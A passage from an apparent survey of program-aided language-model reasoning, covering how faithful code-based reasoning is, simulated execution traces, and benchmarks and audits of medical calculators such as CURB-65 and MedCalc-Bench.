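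The February 2023 version of the paper calls the framework "faithful-by-construction". It argues that the reasoning chain is guaranteed to be a faithful explanation because the answer comes from deterministically executing the chain's symbolic part. This is true of the step from program to answer, and it rules out the lego example. But Lyu and colleagues use Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, which concerns the model's own process. The model's part of the work is the translation, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

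One of their own examples shows how much the answer can depend on the translation. Asked whether a pear would sink in water, the model writes that a pear's density is about 0.6 g/cm³ and water's is 1, and Datalog makes the trivial comparison. The answer depends on the figure of 0.6, which the model produced from its training, and the execution can't show where that figure came from or whether the model had already concluded that pears float.

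The parts in words (subquestions, dependencies and quotations) make the program much easier to follow, but the solver doesn't execute them, and in the main experiments nothing forced them to agree with the code. A comment could quote "2 more cars arrive" above a line that sets the number to 3. Penn ASSET's project page for Lyu and colleagues' work, *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, lists the interpretability of the translation stage as an open challenge.

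Other researchers attach conditions to the guarantee. In *PAL*, Gao and colleagues write that the interpreter's work is correct by construction "given the right program". *Logic-LM* (2023), which has a model translate logic puzzles for symbolic solvers, promises faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct". The condition in *PAL* is a natural one for accuracy. *Logic-LM* seems to confuse faithfulness with accuracy, because a solver executes a wrong formulation just as exactly as a right one. The answer is then wrong, but the program still shows how the solver got it, so a reader can find the mistake there.

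Some later descriptions claim more than any of these. *RM-PoT* (2025) describes a method that rewords mathematical problems before writing code for them, and says that generating Python "can clearly show the reasoning process of LLM". But the code shows the procedure that the model wrote, which may not be how the model reasoned.

### Confidence in programs and in prose

A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. An interpreter returns its results with no measure of confidence, whether the result is 9 apples or a negative number of bumper cars. Any measure of uncertainty therefore has to come from the model, such as the probabilities it assigned to the tokens it wrote or how often repeated samples agree.

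Gao and colleagues compared PAL with chain of thought on the first of these measures. For 20 questions about the colours and positions of objects on a table, they looked for tokens that the model had given a low probability. In the chains of thought, these were often numbers (in seven of the 20 examples), positions such as "right-most" (six), nouns for the objects (six) or properties such as colour (two). In the programs, the model typically gave tokens high probabilities. It also expressed the same idea in the same way each time. The right-most object was always `objects[-1]` in code, whereas in words it was the third, fifth or last item on the list, depending on the question.

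This small comparison was done by hand, and it concerns confidence more than calibration. Assessing calibration would also require knowing how often confident programs are wrong. A model can assign a high probability to `objects[-1]` after putting the objects into the list in the wrong order. Standard notation probably makes tokens more predictable whether or not the program fits the question, so a high probability for the code is not enough to show that the values in it are right.

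Comparing many samples partly avoids this problem. The model writes many programs for the same question, Python runs them all, and the most common result becomes the answer. Programs that look different but compute the same thing count together. With 40 samples per question, PAL's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.0% to 80.4%, while chain of thought with the same model rose from 65.6% to 78.0%. Wrong answers must therefore be more scattered than right ones for both methods, and the share of samples that agree gives some indication of whether to trust the result. Comparing samples doesn't protect against a mistake the model makes every time, such as reading "raised blood urea nitrogen" as a value in mmol/L.

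### Programs written for a single question

The original experiments used questions suited to programs, and their prompts included worked examples. In *Once Upon an Input*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) tested a broader range of questions without worked examples. They asked Gemini-2.0-Flash to write a program for each question, as in Program of Thoughts, using 30 datasets that included logic, mathematics, family relationships and questions about images.

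On tasks that mostly called for an algorithm, more than half of the programs were trivial, meaning the answer was written into the code. Another 6.3% had syntax errors, and 11.5% returned the wrong type of value, such as text where the question asked for a number. One trivial program was for a question about how many large objects were in certain positions in a picture. In it, the model set two counts to zero, reasoned about the picture in comments, then set the counts to 2 and 1 and added them. The program returned 3 when the right answer was 1, even though the interpreter guaranteed that the addition was correct.

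Stein and colleagues' remedy is per-instance program synthesis, or PIPS. It separates the two things that a PAL program mixes together. The model first turns the question into structured data, $c(x)$, with named objects, their attributes and their relations. It then writes a program $P$ that takes these data as input, so that the answer is

$$y = P(c(x))$$

An evaluator, made up of an interpreter and a language model, checks the program for hard-coded answers, syntax errors, wrong types and unfinished code. If it finds a fault, the model revises the program, the data or both, up to a fixed number of times. If no version passes, the system uses the last one.

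With Gemini-2.0-Flash, the method reduced the number of faulty programs on algorithmic tasks by 65.1% and raised accuracy over Program of Thoughts by 8.6 points. With OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, the accuracy gains were 5.7 and 0.8 points. These are harmonic means over the datasets, which give extra weight to tasks a method does badly on. None of the checks requires knowing the right answer, so they can't establish that the program fits the question. For example, a program that compares BUN in mg/dL with 7 would pass them all.

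PIPS also selects between code and chain of thought for each question. Before answering, the model scores ten criteria, such as how easy the problem is to formalise and how likely its code is to run. The choice based on these scores was right in 65% of cases, so the model's predictions of its own success are informative but fairly rough.

A log of a PIPS run can include the structured data $c(x)$, every version of the program, the evaluator's feedback and the values from the final run. This is a good deal more than PAL records, and it lets a reader compare $c(x)$ with the question before looking at any code. The log does not include the reasons behind the extraction, the model's self-assigned scores or the part of the evaluation done by a language model.

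Models trained to reason at length raise a further problem because they write thousands of words before the program and may try to solve the task there. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, examined 2,000 such outputs from three models. The tasks were scheduling meetings, planning routes between appointments, solving logic puzzles and stacking blocks. Although the prompt instructed the models to write a program and leave the solving to it, 85% of the reasoning texts contained attempts to solve the problem, and 77% contained a complete answer before the program began.

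Most of the programs then computed the answer from scratch. Of the 1,791 that ran, 163 (9%) reused something from the answer in the reasoning text, and only 47 simply printed it. That is far below the rate in Stein and colleagues' experiment, probably in part because the models were newer, the prompt was explicit and all the tasks required a search. Forty of the 47 came from one model on one task.

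Of the 84 independent programs written alongside incorrect reasoning text, 27 still produced a correct answer, compared with none of the 19 programs that printed the answer from the text. But 37 of the 84 returned the same wrong answer as the text, presumably because the model had misread the problem before writing either. Agreement between a model's reasoning and its program is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people who worked separately.

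Warnings in the prompt reduced the premature solving by only about a quarter. Amonkar and colleagues removed 97% of it, with no loss of accuracy, by replacing the values in the problem with placeholders and giving the program the real values only when it ran. A model that doesn't know the values can't work out the answer first and fit the program to it. Likewise, the `curb65` function can't be fitted to a patient's answer if whoever writes it hasn't seen the patient. For a written rule, this is a strong reason to keep the code separate from the extraction, in addition to having to review the code only once.

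Even the reasoning text isn't always available. Amonkar and colleagues had to leave out Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini because their providers return at most a summary of the models' reasoning. For these models, the program and its trace may be the most detailed record an outside reader can get.

### Running code in stages

PAL runs its program once, after the model has finished writing. Gao and colleagues mention the alternative of running the code piece by piece and showing the model each result before it writes the next piece. This has since become common. CodeAct, for example, is an agent that repeatedly writes some code, reads the output and decides what to do next.

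The guarantee then applies to each piece separately. Let $z_k$ be the $k$-th piece of code, $o_k$ its output and $s_k$ the variables that exist after it has run. Then

$$(o_k, s_k) = \mathrm{Exec}(z_k, s_{k-1}), \qquad z_{k+1} \sim p(z \mid x, z_1, o_1, \ldots, z_k, o_k; \theta)$$

The interpreter determines every output, but the model chooses how to continue after each one. For the CURB-65 patient, it might first convert the BUN and see 5.355. If the next piece of code uses the variable `urea_mmol_l`, the value passes on exactly. If the model retypes the number instead, it can make a mistake. It can also write "urea normal" without ever comparing the value with the threshold. The log contains all the code and outputs, so a reader can find a retyped value. The log includes how the model interpreted an output and why it stopped only if the model wrote these down, and what it wrote is chain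 of thought. The final answer is also chain of thought if the model states it in a sentence instead of returning a variable.

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) introduces a method that leaves much more of the data in the interpreter. The system starts a Python session that stays open and stores the user's text in it as a variable. It gives the model only the text's length, its beginning and instructions for accessing parts of it, and the model writes code to read those parts. After each step, the model receives only a shortened version of what the code printed, while the full results remain in variables. The process ends when the code sets a variable called `Final`.

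The code can also call a language model on any piece of the text, including inside a loop. Suppose a hospital wants to know how many of 1,000 notes report new confusion. The main model could write a loop that asks a second model whether each note reports new confusion, stores the replies in a list and counts the positive ones. A log of this run would show that the loop covered all 1,000 notes, the reply for each one, and that the count was correct. It wouldn't show why the second model answered yes for a note that says "muddled last night".

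These calls break one of the conditions for the guarantee because a model now takes part in the execution. A weaker version still holds if the session records the replies. Given the code, the text and the replies $y_1, \ldots, y_m$, the final variable does not depend on either model. A reader can check the run by executing the code again with the stored replies and judging the replies separately.

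Zhang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls, and compared it with GPT-5 alone. On OOLONG, where the system has to classify a long list of questions and summarise the results, GPT-5 alone scored 44.0 and the method scored 56.0. On a harder version that involves pairs of items, the scores were 0.1 and 58.0. Without the calls, the method scored only 36.0 on OOLONG, less than GPT-5 alone. That makes sense, because classifying a question by its meaning is another step for which there is no ordinary code.

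Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenCode work similarly, but use files and commands instead of a single session. In the same experiments, OpenCode with GPT-5 scored 18.0 on questions about large codebases when the material was in the prompt, and 64.0 when it was in a file the agent could search. Keeping the data in a file also makes it easier to check what the agent read. If the agent searches a patient's file with a command, a reader can see in the log which lines it had retrieved when it chose a urea value, whereas if the whole file is in the prompt, the reader can tell only that the model had access to all of it.

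## Having the model simulate the code

Some rules contain very little that an interpreter can run. One task in BIG-Bench Hard is to decide whether a sentence about sport is plausible, such as "Lionel Messi hit a home run". The procedure is to find the player's sport, find the sport that the action belongs to, and check whether they match. The first two steps are calls to `sport_for`, the function in Cohen and Cohen's programs that has no general code. Legal rules contain such steps too, for example deciding whether an applicant had "good reason" to miss a deadline.

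In a recursive language model, the code can call a second model for such a step. Alternatively, the model can write the value itself, in program notation, where Python would have returned one.

### Scratchpads

The notation comes from work on a different problem. Language models could already write short programs but were poor at predicting what those programs would return. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) thought this was partly because the network had to produce the result in one pass through a fixed number of layers, however many steps the program took. They therefore had the model first write intermediate results in a part of the output they called a scratchpad. The network reads this text on every later pass, so a longer calculation gets more computation, and the activations don't have to hold every intermediate value.

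For Python programs, the scratchpad was a simulated trace that alternated between the line executed and the variables' values. One of their programs doubles its input, `v0`, twice, using `v4` to count down. For an input of 5, the middle of the trace would be:

```
state: {"v0": 5, "v4": 2}
line:  v4 -= 1
state: {"v0": 5, "v4": 1}
line:  v0 *= 2
state: {"v0": 10, "v4": 1}
```

Nye and colleagues trained a model with 137 billion parameters to write such traces. On small artificial programs, its accuracy was 41.5%, compared with 20% for a model trained to give the output directly. Programs that people had written were harder. With only a few hundred training tasks, the model that wrote traces solved 5.1% of the test tasks, while the model that gave the output directly solved 10.3%. After training on far more traces, the model that wrote traces solved 26.6%.

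They also checked whether the whole trace was correct, which matters more to someone who wants to read it. With the small training set, the model gave the right output in 24.6% of runs, but the whole trace was correct in only 6.7%, so most right outputs came with a trace that had at least one mistake. With the largest training set, the two figures were 46.0% and 41.9%, which made a right output much better evidence that the trace was correct.

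### Chain of Code

With a scratchpad, the model simulates every line, including those that Python could run. *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives the model only the lines that Python can't run. As in program-aided reasoning, the model first writes a program, but the program may call functions that don't exist, such as `is_sarcastic`. Software then tries each line in Python. If a line causes an error, the software shows the model the question, the earlier lines and the history of the variables, and the model writes the new values. Python then continues with those values.

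One of Li and colleagues' examples has three lines:

| Line | What executes it | Value of `answer` afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `answer = 0` | Python | 0 |
| `answer += is_sarcastic('you don't say')` | The model | 1 |
| `answer += 1` | Python | 2 |

With text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model now several generations old, the method solved 84% of BIG-Bench Hard, 12 percentage points more than chain of thought. With GPT-4, it solved 91%.

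The accuracy figures are mostly of historical interest, but splitting the work between Python and the model is still useful to a reader. The software can track which lines Python ran and label each value as computed or simulated. In a CURB-65 program with a line such as `confusion = is_confused(note)`, the reader would know to check that value against the note and could trust Python's addition.

How the programmer or the model divides the code into lines affects how much the model has to simulate, though. In the table, the model writes the new value of `answer` for the sarcastic remark instead of just returning True, so it does the addition as well as the judgement. If the call to `is_sarcastic` were on its own line, Python would do the addition.

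A more serious weakness is that Chain of Code passes a line to the model after any error. In the CURB-65 program, `int(None)` stopped the run when nobody had recorded the patient's mental state. Under Chain of Code, the model would simulate that line and might write `confusion_point = 0`, and the program would return an ordinary-looking score. The software can't distinguish a step that has no code from a bug or a missing input. For a written rule, it would be safer to list in advance the functions that the model may simulate and let every other error stop the run.

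### Program Trace Prompting

In Cohen and Cohen's method, Program Trace Prompting, the model sees traces from a small example program and then writes a whole trace itself. They wrote each program to follow the reasoning in three existing worked examples in prose. They call such a program a mock, the software testers' word for a simple stand-in for a complex system.

The prompt contains the mock's traces and a stub for every function. A stub gives the function's name, the types of its inputs and output, and a description, but no code. For instance, the stub for `sport_for` might be:

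```
def sport_for(phrase: str) -> str:
    """Name the sport that a player or an action belongs to."""
    ...
```

The prompt then asks the model to predict what the program would print for a new sentence. For the one about Messi, it might generate:

```
Calling sport_for('Lionel Messi')...
...sport_for returned 'soccer'
Calling sport_for('hit a home run')...
...sport_for returned 'baseball'
Calling consistent_sports('soccer', 'baseball')...
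...consistent_sports returned False
Final answer: no
```

No program exists that could have produced this trace. The model inferred the order of the steps from three examples, and what each step means from the stubs and its general knowledge.

Cohen and Cohen tested the method on all 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, using a 2024 Sonnet model from Anthropic. They used 60 questions per task to design the mocks and the rest to test them. The stricter notation did not lower this model's average accuracy, which was 86.4%, compared with 85.5% for chain of thought with the original examples. On most tasks the difference was small. Accuracy with the traces was significantly higher on three tasks, including multi-step arithmetic (87.9% against 73.7%), and significantly lower on two, including working out the order of objects from clues (87.9% against 96.3%).

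The model also kept to the notation. In 99.3% of cases, the calls were well-formed, meaning that every "Calling" line had a matching "returned" line, and the model never called a function that wasn't in the prompt. A well-formed call can still return the wrong sport, but the consistent notation lets software split almost any of these traces into steps, which makes it easier to locate errors and test whether a step depends only on its stated inputs.

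Switching from chain of thought to traces hurt weaker models more. On a subset of six tasks, four of the five open models that Cohen and Cohen tried lost between 9 and 13 points, and one commercial model fell from 92.6% to 68.0%. Most of the stronger models stayed within three or four points of their chain-of-thought scores. Someone who wants to use a small model, for example because patient records can't leave the hospital, therefore can't assume that traces will be as accurate as chain of thought.

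### How reliably models execute what they are given

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent. The probability that a trace of $n$ steps is right throughout is then

$$P(\text{no error}) = p^n$$

With $p = 0.99$, the formula gives 92% for the eight calculated lines of the CURB-65 program, but 38% for a procedure with 95 steps. Real errors aren't independent, because some steps are harder than others and one mistake can cause the next. Still, the formula shows why a model that handles short rules well may fail on long ones.

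Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, measured the effect of length on 15 models with between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters. Each of the 55,000 examples gives the model two numbers and a list of instructions. The first two variables, $S_1$ and $S_2$, are the given numbers. Each later one combines two earlier variables with an operation $o_t$:

$$S_t = S_i \; o_t \; S_j, \qquad o_t \in \{+, -, \times, \div\}$$

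The prompt contains the entire procedure, and the model has to return the last value. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Even so, the models' first answers were correct on average 63% of the time for five steps and 20% of the time for 95 steps.

Accuracy also fell by an average of 23.85 points when steps could use values from up to seven steps earlier, instead of only from the previous step. Many real rules rely on earlier values in this way. The last line of the CURB-65 program adds up five values from earlier lines, and the last page of a tax form may refer to an amount on the first.

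Panda and colleagues also examined the errors in the outputs. On longer procedures, models more often wrote fewer steps than the instructions contained. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the share of outputs with the right number of steps was 57 percentage points lower at 95 steps than at five. OpenAI's open 120-billion-parameter model frequently answered very early, often without writing any intermediate steps, so the reader had no trace to check. Models almost never corrected a wrong first answer later in the output.

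These figures probably understate how well models can follow a scoring rule. In procedures made up only of multiplications, some results exceeded $10^{190}$, and the researchers compared answers to three decimal places. Models scored about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. The share of outputs with an answer in the requested format also fell by about 25 points between the shortest and longest procedures, so missing answers may account for much of the decline.

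*L0-Reasoning Bench* (Sun, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of the arithmetic by using small generated Python functions whose only operations on numbers are addition, subtraction and tests for equality. The functions also contain loops, branches and changes to lists. The prompt shows the function with four example traces, and the model has to write the trace for a new input. It gets credit only if the entire trace matches Python's. The researchers also counted the steps before the first error. The average trace had about 126 steps. The table gives single-attempt results for some of the 20 models.

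| Model | Traces entirely right | Average steps before the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 95.1% | 118.6 |
| o1 | 92.0% | 122.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.5% | 115.7 |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 112.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 63.0% | 99.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 6.5% | 33.2 |

Models that reasoned at length before writing the trace generally did better than others of similar size, but all the models got worse as the traces got longer. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, scored over 95% on traces of about 13 steps but 82% on traces of about 246 steps. GPT-4o often failed by skipping steps near the end of the trace, so a reader who checked only the first page would miss these errors.

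Sun and colleagues tried two simple remedies. Sampling 31 traces and taking the most common one raised QwQ-32B's score from 86.6% to 96.1%. Putting more example traces in the prompt helped on short programs but could hurt on long ones. On the longest traces, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 38.6% with eight examples and 23.4% with 32, although every example showed the same program and the prompt was within the model's limit.

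Traces from reasoning models are also harder to interpret. These models write a long chain of thought before the trace that Sun and colleagues graded. If a model makes and corrects a mistake in its chain of thought, the trace may show only the corrected version. The values in the trace can then all be correct even though the model didn't work through the steps in the order shown.

The percentages are a poor guide to the best current systems, because neither study covers the commercial models of 2026, which probably make fewer mistakes. Both studies test how well models carry values from one line to the next, but not how well they handle steps that call for judgement, and a simulated trace needs both. If every step has code, it makes more sense to let Python run it.

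### Training on real execution traces

An interpreter can produce any number of correct traces, which makes them attractive training data. In *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) collected about 300,000 Python functions, generated inputs automatically, and recorded more than 1.5 million runs. They trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these recordings to compare three trace formats. A full scratchpad lists all the local variables after every line, as in Nye and colleagues' work. A compact scratchpad lists only the variables that changed. In a dynamic scratchpad, the model replaces its previous description of the complete state with the current one.

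The table shows how often the models predicted the correct output on CruxEval, a benchmark of short functions, and on longer functions with nested loops. The last column is for a function that repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and counts the steps until the number reaches 1.

| Format | Short functions | Nested loops | Counting function |
|---|---|---|---|
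| Output only | 49.3% | 47.3% | 4 of 9 inputs |
| Full scratchpad | 78.7% | 64.5% | 4 of 9 |
| Compact scratchpad | 79.7% | 77.4% | 5 of 9 |
| Dynamic scratchpad | 73.3% | 73.1% | 8 of 9 |

The compact scratchpad did best on both sets of functions, and the dynamic scratchpad did best on very long runs. On a program that simulates a binary counter, the model with the dynamic scratchpad made 14,055 correct predictions in a row. But it failed on a smaller input to the same program, so one long success does not show that a model can execute a procedure reliably.

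Errors accumulated on short functions too. With the dynamic scratchpad, the model predicted 96.3% of single steps correctly but 73.3% of final outputs. The runs averaged about eight steps, and $0.963^8$ is about 0.74, so multiplying the per-step accuracies predicts the final accuracy well here. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also tried splitting each line into the smaller instructions that Python uses internally. The model then got 98.8% of the steps right but needed about 39 of them, and the final accuracy was almost the same (73.5%). Smaller steps help only if they are also easier, and many of the errors involved finding a particular character in a string, which the smaller instructions don't break down any further.

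The dynamic format also lets a reader check each state without reading the whole history, provided the surrounding software saves every state. At each step, the model sees the code, the original call and the current state, but no earlier states, so the state it writes must include everything the next step needs. For example, if a loop goes through the letters a, b and a, the value "a" doesn't show whether the loop is at its first or third item, so the state must include a counter. In the other formats, the model can work out the position from the earlier text.

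Meta trained a larger model on such data, the 32-billion-parameter *CWM* (Code World Model), and released its weights in September 2025. A stage between general training and final tuning included Python traces and records of software agents at work. *Debugging code world models*, a follow-up from February 2026, explains the name. A world model predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. Here the actions are the lines of code and the state is the variables' values. The model predicts both, so it has to work out which line comes next in a branch or loop. It writes two dots for a variable that hasn't changed, as in a compact scratchpad, so a reader may have to look back several lines for the value.

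Eguchi and Akiba, in *Making LLMs Program Interpreters via Execution Trace Chain of Thought*, built an interpreter called PyTracify instead of using Python's own records. PyTracify prints detailed traces in a systematic format, and they trained a model to write these traces as its chain of thought. The model did better than other models of similar size on two benchmarks for predicting what code returns.

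Simulating code well doesn't seem to make a model much better at other tasks. When Armengol-Estapé and colleagues added compact traces to a model's general training on code, its score on HumanEval, a test of writing programs, rose only from 56.7% to 58.5%. Training on raw traces can even lower a model's scores. In *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*, Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 15,000 examples. When the examples were raw traces, its average score on tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning fell from 56.7 to 36.4.

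Results improved when a larger model was first told to rewrite the traces as prose, describing the steps as a person would when working through the code in their head and keeping the recorded values. Training the small model on these texts raised its average to 58.5. It also wrote about 20% less, with less repetition.

To check the rewritten texts, Jung and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model look for errors in 200 of them. It found no errors in 91.5%, compared with 73.0% of texts that a model had written without seeing a trace. The original traces were correct, so the rewriting apparently introduced mistakes into some of the others. The trained model also writes in this style about new problems, where the text is not based on a trace. A sentence such as "now the total is 14" is then ordinary chain of thought, though it may sound like a report of a calculation that Python carried out.

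### Comparing simulated searches with real ones

If a simulated program is complete, an interpreter can run it afterwards to check how accurate the simulation was. *FLARE* (Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) presents a method based on this check. It uses Prolog, a language in which a program consists of facts and rules. Prolog answers a query by searching for a way to derive it from those facts and rules, and backtracks when an attempt fails.

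One example question is whether all parts of the aloe vera plant taste good. The model writes out a plan, then a Prolog program with facts about the plant, then the search that Prolog might perform, and finally the answer. No interpreter runs the program, so it can contain mistakes that would stop Prolog, and the model can fill gaps in it with general knowledge.

This tolerance made a large practical difference. Arakelyan and colleagues compared the method with Lyu and colleagues' faithful chain of thought, which needs programs that run. With three of the four models, none of them specialised in code, faithful chain of thought scored zero on at least six of nine datasets. Results against ordinary chain of thought were mixed. With GPT-3.5, simulated search did better on questions like the one about aloe vera (65.5% against 51.7%) but worse on judging sentences about sport (85.6% against 95.8%).

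To measure faithfulness, the researchers ran all the programs in Prolog and discarded those that caused an error. For the rest, they compared the real search with the simulated one using ROUGE-Lsum, a score developed for judging summaries. It compares the texts line by line, measuring the longest sequence of words that appear in both in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. Models whose simulated searches were closer to the real ones also tended to answer more questions correctly.

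Their use of "faithfulness" is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's. The score measures whether the model's text matches what Prolog does with the same program, but not whether the network used that text to reach its answer. Small but important errors also lower the score only slightly. If a simulated CURB-65 trace had the wrong urea point, and therefore the wrong score and risk band, most of its lines would still match the real trace. It would fail under Sun and colleagues' criterion, which requires an exact match.

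Arakelyan and colleagues also compare the search with the program directly, without running anything. If the search uses a fact that the program doesn't contain, they count it as hallucinated, unless the model derived it during the search, as when it adds 5 and 6 to get 11. If the program contains a fact that the search never uses, they take this as a sign that the model explored the problem incompletely or wrote down something irrelevant. Searches that led to correct answers had 8.6% higher overlap between their relations and the program's, and 3.6% fewer unused relations.

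Checking a written rule this way could reveal that the model had left out a criterion or used a threshold that isn't in the program, but it wouldn't catch a false statement that appears in both places. For example, if the program states that aloe vera's outer leaf tastes pleasant and the search repeats it, the check would find no discrepancy.

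## Clinical scores, decision rules and guidelines

Computers ran clinical rules long before language models existed. Lu and colleagues mention two early systems, Arden Syntax and PROforma, which let specialists write decision rules that a computer could run. Both worked on structured data, such as a potassium result in a database field, so they couldn't use a fact that a doctor had recorded only in a sentence. A language model can read the sentence and fill in the field. How well language models and coded rules work together depends on the rule. Medical calculators are the easiest to test because each question has a single right answer.

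### Medical calculators

MedCalc-Bench (Khandekar et al., 2024) tests whether a model can calculate one result, such as LDL cholesterol, from a patient note. Its 1,047 questions cover 55 calculators. Nineteen of these add up points for a list of criteria, as CURB-65 does, and need between 3 and 31 facts about the patient. The other 36 apply an equation with up to seven inputs. Scores and dates must match the reference answer exactly, while other results can be up to 5% off.

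GPT-4 extracted values from published case notes, medical professionals corrected them, and a program for each calculator computed the reference answers. For 21 calculators the researchers found no suitable notes, so they generated some from templates and had clinicians write others.

GPT-4 did best of the eight models tested. It answered 20.8% of the questions correctly when it gave only the answer, 37.9% with chain of thought, and 50.9% when the prompt also contained a worked example for the same calculator. The researchers had GPT-4 classify the mistakes, and a manual check of 200 classifications found 89% of them correct. Without the worked example, GPT-4 used a wrong rule in 35% of all its answers, extracted a wrong value in 19% and miscalculated in 8%. With the example, wrong rules fell to 20% and wrong values to 13%, but miscalculations doubled to 16%.

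The model probably hadn't become worse at arithmetic. Each answer was classified only by its first mistake, so a wrong rule hid any later arithmetic error. In one case, GPT-4 used the right rule and values to write the LDL cholesterol as 215 − 10 − (385 / 5), but gave the result as 142 instead of 128.

### Mistakes in the calculators themselves

*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) compares the code for all 55 of the benchmark's calculators with the original publications and guidelines, and reports more than 20 errors. The program for an index of a patient's other illnesses used a misspelled variable name, `liver_diease`, so it never gave any patient points for liver disease. In the program for APACHE II, a severity score for intensive care, two parts of the code used different names for the same variable, so patients with chronic organ failure did not get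 the points for it. Python ran both programs without an error, and their results became reference answers.

Some of the corrections are debatable. Krohn-Grimberghe replaced one liver score with a newer version, which is more an update than a correction. The audit also raised the CURB-65 limit for blood urea nitrogen from more than 19 to more than 20 mg/dL, though only the old limit agrees with the unit conversion. Krohn-Grimberghe did the audit alone, using language models to help review the code, so an independent check would be useful.

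Even so, the audit suggests that any rule executor can contain errors its users miss. Many research groups had used these 55 short programs, and at least two of the programs had been dropping points from the score because of a variable's name. With fixed code, though, one correction removes such a mistake for every patient.

### What happens when the model has the formula

Krohn-Grimberghe also tested prompts that included the calculator's specification (its formula or scoring table and the definition of each input). The tests used two mid-range models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and questions from a corrected version of the benchmark.

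| Model | Questions | Without the specification | With the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 1,100 | 51.9% | 81.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 275 | 36.0% | 85.5% |

Adding detailed instructions on how to work through the note made almost no further difference (82.0% and 84.0%), so most of the gain seems to come from having the rule. Part of the apparent poor recall comes from version differences. Several calculators have an old and a new version, and a model may recall one when the benchmark uses the other.

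The size of the gain is less certain. Both models could run Python, and Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that GLM-4.6V, the older model, did so without instructions, which would explain why it scored higher at the start. Unlike the original prompt, the prompt with the specification also asked for a list of the extracted values and their units, which may have helped too.

Krohn-Grimberghe attributes about 30 percentage points of the benchmark's difficulty to recall, 5 to 13 to arithmetic and 3 to 5 to extraction. The experiment directly supports the recall figure. The split between arithmetic and extraction has much weaker support because it relies on a comparison with GPT-5.2-Thinking. That model solved 140 of the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still got wrong, but it had calculation tools and is probably also better at reading, so either advantage could explain the 140. Of the 58 it missed, Krohn-Grimberghe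 judged 29 to be real mistakes by the model, 19 to be faults in the reference answers or grading, and 10 to be ambiguous.

For someone who gives a model a written rule, recall is no longer the problem, so the low scores that models get on MedCalc-Bench from memory are a poor guide. Extraction remains a problem, and exact arithmetic can't make up for it. One note describes a man of 51 who weighs 49 kg. His creatinine was 1.0 mg/dL at an outpatient visit in July and 2.0 when he came to the emergency department six days later. The task is to estimate how well his kidneys clear creatinine, in millilitres per minute, with a formula that for men is

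$$\text{clearance} = \frac{(140 - \text{age}) \times \text{weight}}{72 \times \text{creatinine}}$$

The benchmark's answer, 30.3, uses the value from the emergency department. GLM-4.7 used the value from July and got 60.6. It identified both visits but treated the July outpatient visit as an admission. Ignoring the July visit wouldn't work either, because the note records the patient's weight only there.

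### Choosing a calculator

MedCalc-Bench names the calculator in the question. In practice, a doctor may want to know a patient's risk of stroke, so someone has to choose the right calculator first.

AgentMD, the system with 2,164 calculators written by a model, does this in two stages. A search model finds the ten calculators whose descriptions best fit the case, and a language model picks one, fills in its inputs and runs the code. On 350 multiple-choice questions about patients' risks, the system answered 87.7% correctly with GPT-4 as the language model, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4 using chain of thought alone. It chose the intended calculator in only 82.3% of cases, so some of its right answers must have come from a different calculator or a guess.

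The collection's main advantage is its size. In a random sample of 50 of its less cited calculators, 96% had no online version. But the programs are based on the abstracts of medical papers, which often leave out details. The programs agreed with hand calculations in 91.6% of 500 tests with inputs generated by GPT-4, but in only 84.0% of 100 tests that people designed with values close to the thresholds. Some faults, like the missing urea conversion in CURB-65, probably show up only in a certain range of values.

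*MedCalc-Pro* (Zhao, Hou et al., 2026) presents a harder benchmark with 2,268 cases and 77 calculators. In 1,048 cases, one calculator is enough and the question names it. Another 1,158 need several calculators, and the question describes only a clinical aim. For example, a doctor deciding about blood thinners may ask about the risks of stroke and bleeding, which requires two separate scores. In the remaining 62, one calculator uses the result of another, as when APACHE II includes points that depend on the Glasgow Coma Scale.

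Their system rewrites the question in several ways, searches for suitable calculators and lets the model choose any number of them. If one calculator depends on another, the system runs the other first. Before running a calculator, it checks that every input is present and has the right type and unit and an allowed value, then compares the inputs with the note. If a check fails, the model has to extract the values again. The table shows how often the final scores were right when OpenAI's open 120-billion-parameter model read the notes. MedRaC looks up a formula and has the model write code for it, MeNTi calls ready-made calculators, and ReAct is a general method where a model alternates between reasoning and using tools.

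| Method | One named calculator | Several calculators | Nested calculators |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedRaC | 75.4% | 13.7% | 0.0% |
| MeNTi | 58.4% | 15.6% | 61.3% |
| ReAct | 55.1% | 37.6% | 11.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 80.2% | 59.5% | 75.8% |

MedRaC failed completely on the nested cases because the questions no longer contained a calculator's name, and its search found no formulas without one. In Zhao and colleagues' own system, the checks were most useful for nested cases, where removing them lowered the share of correct final scores from 75.8% to 64.5%. The system takes its logic for 46 calculators from MedCalc-Bench, so any faults remaining in that code would carry over.

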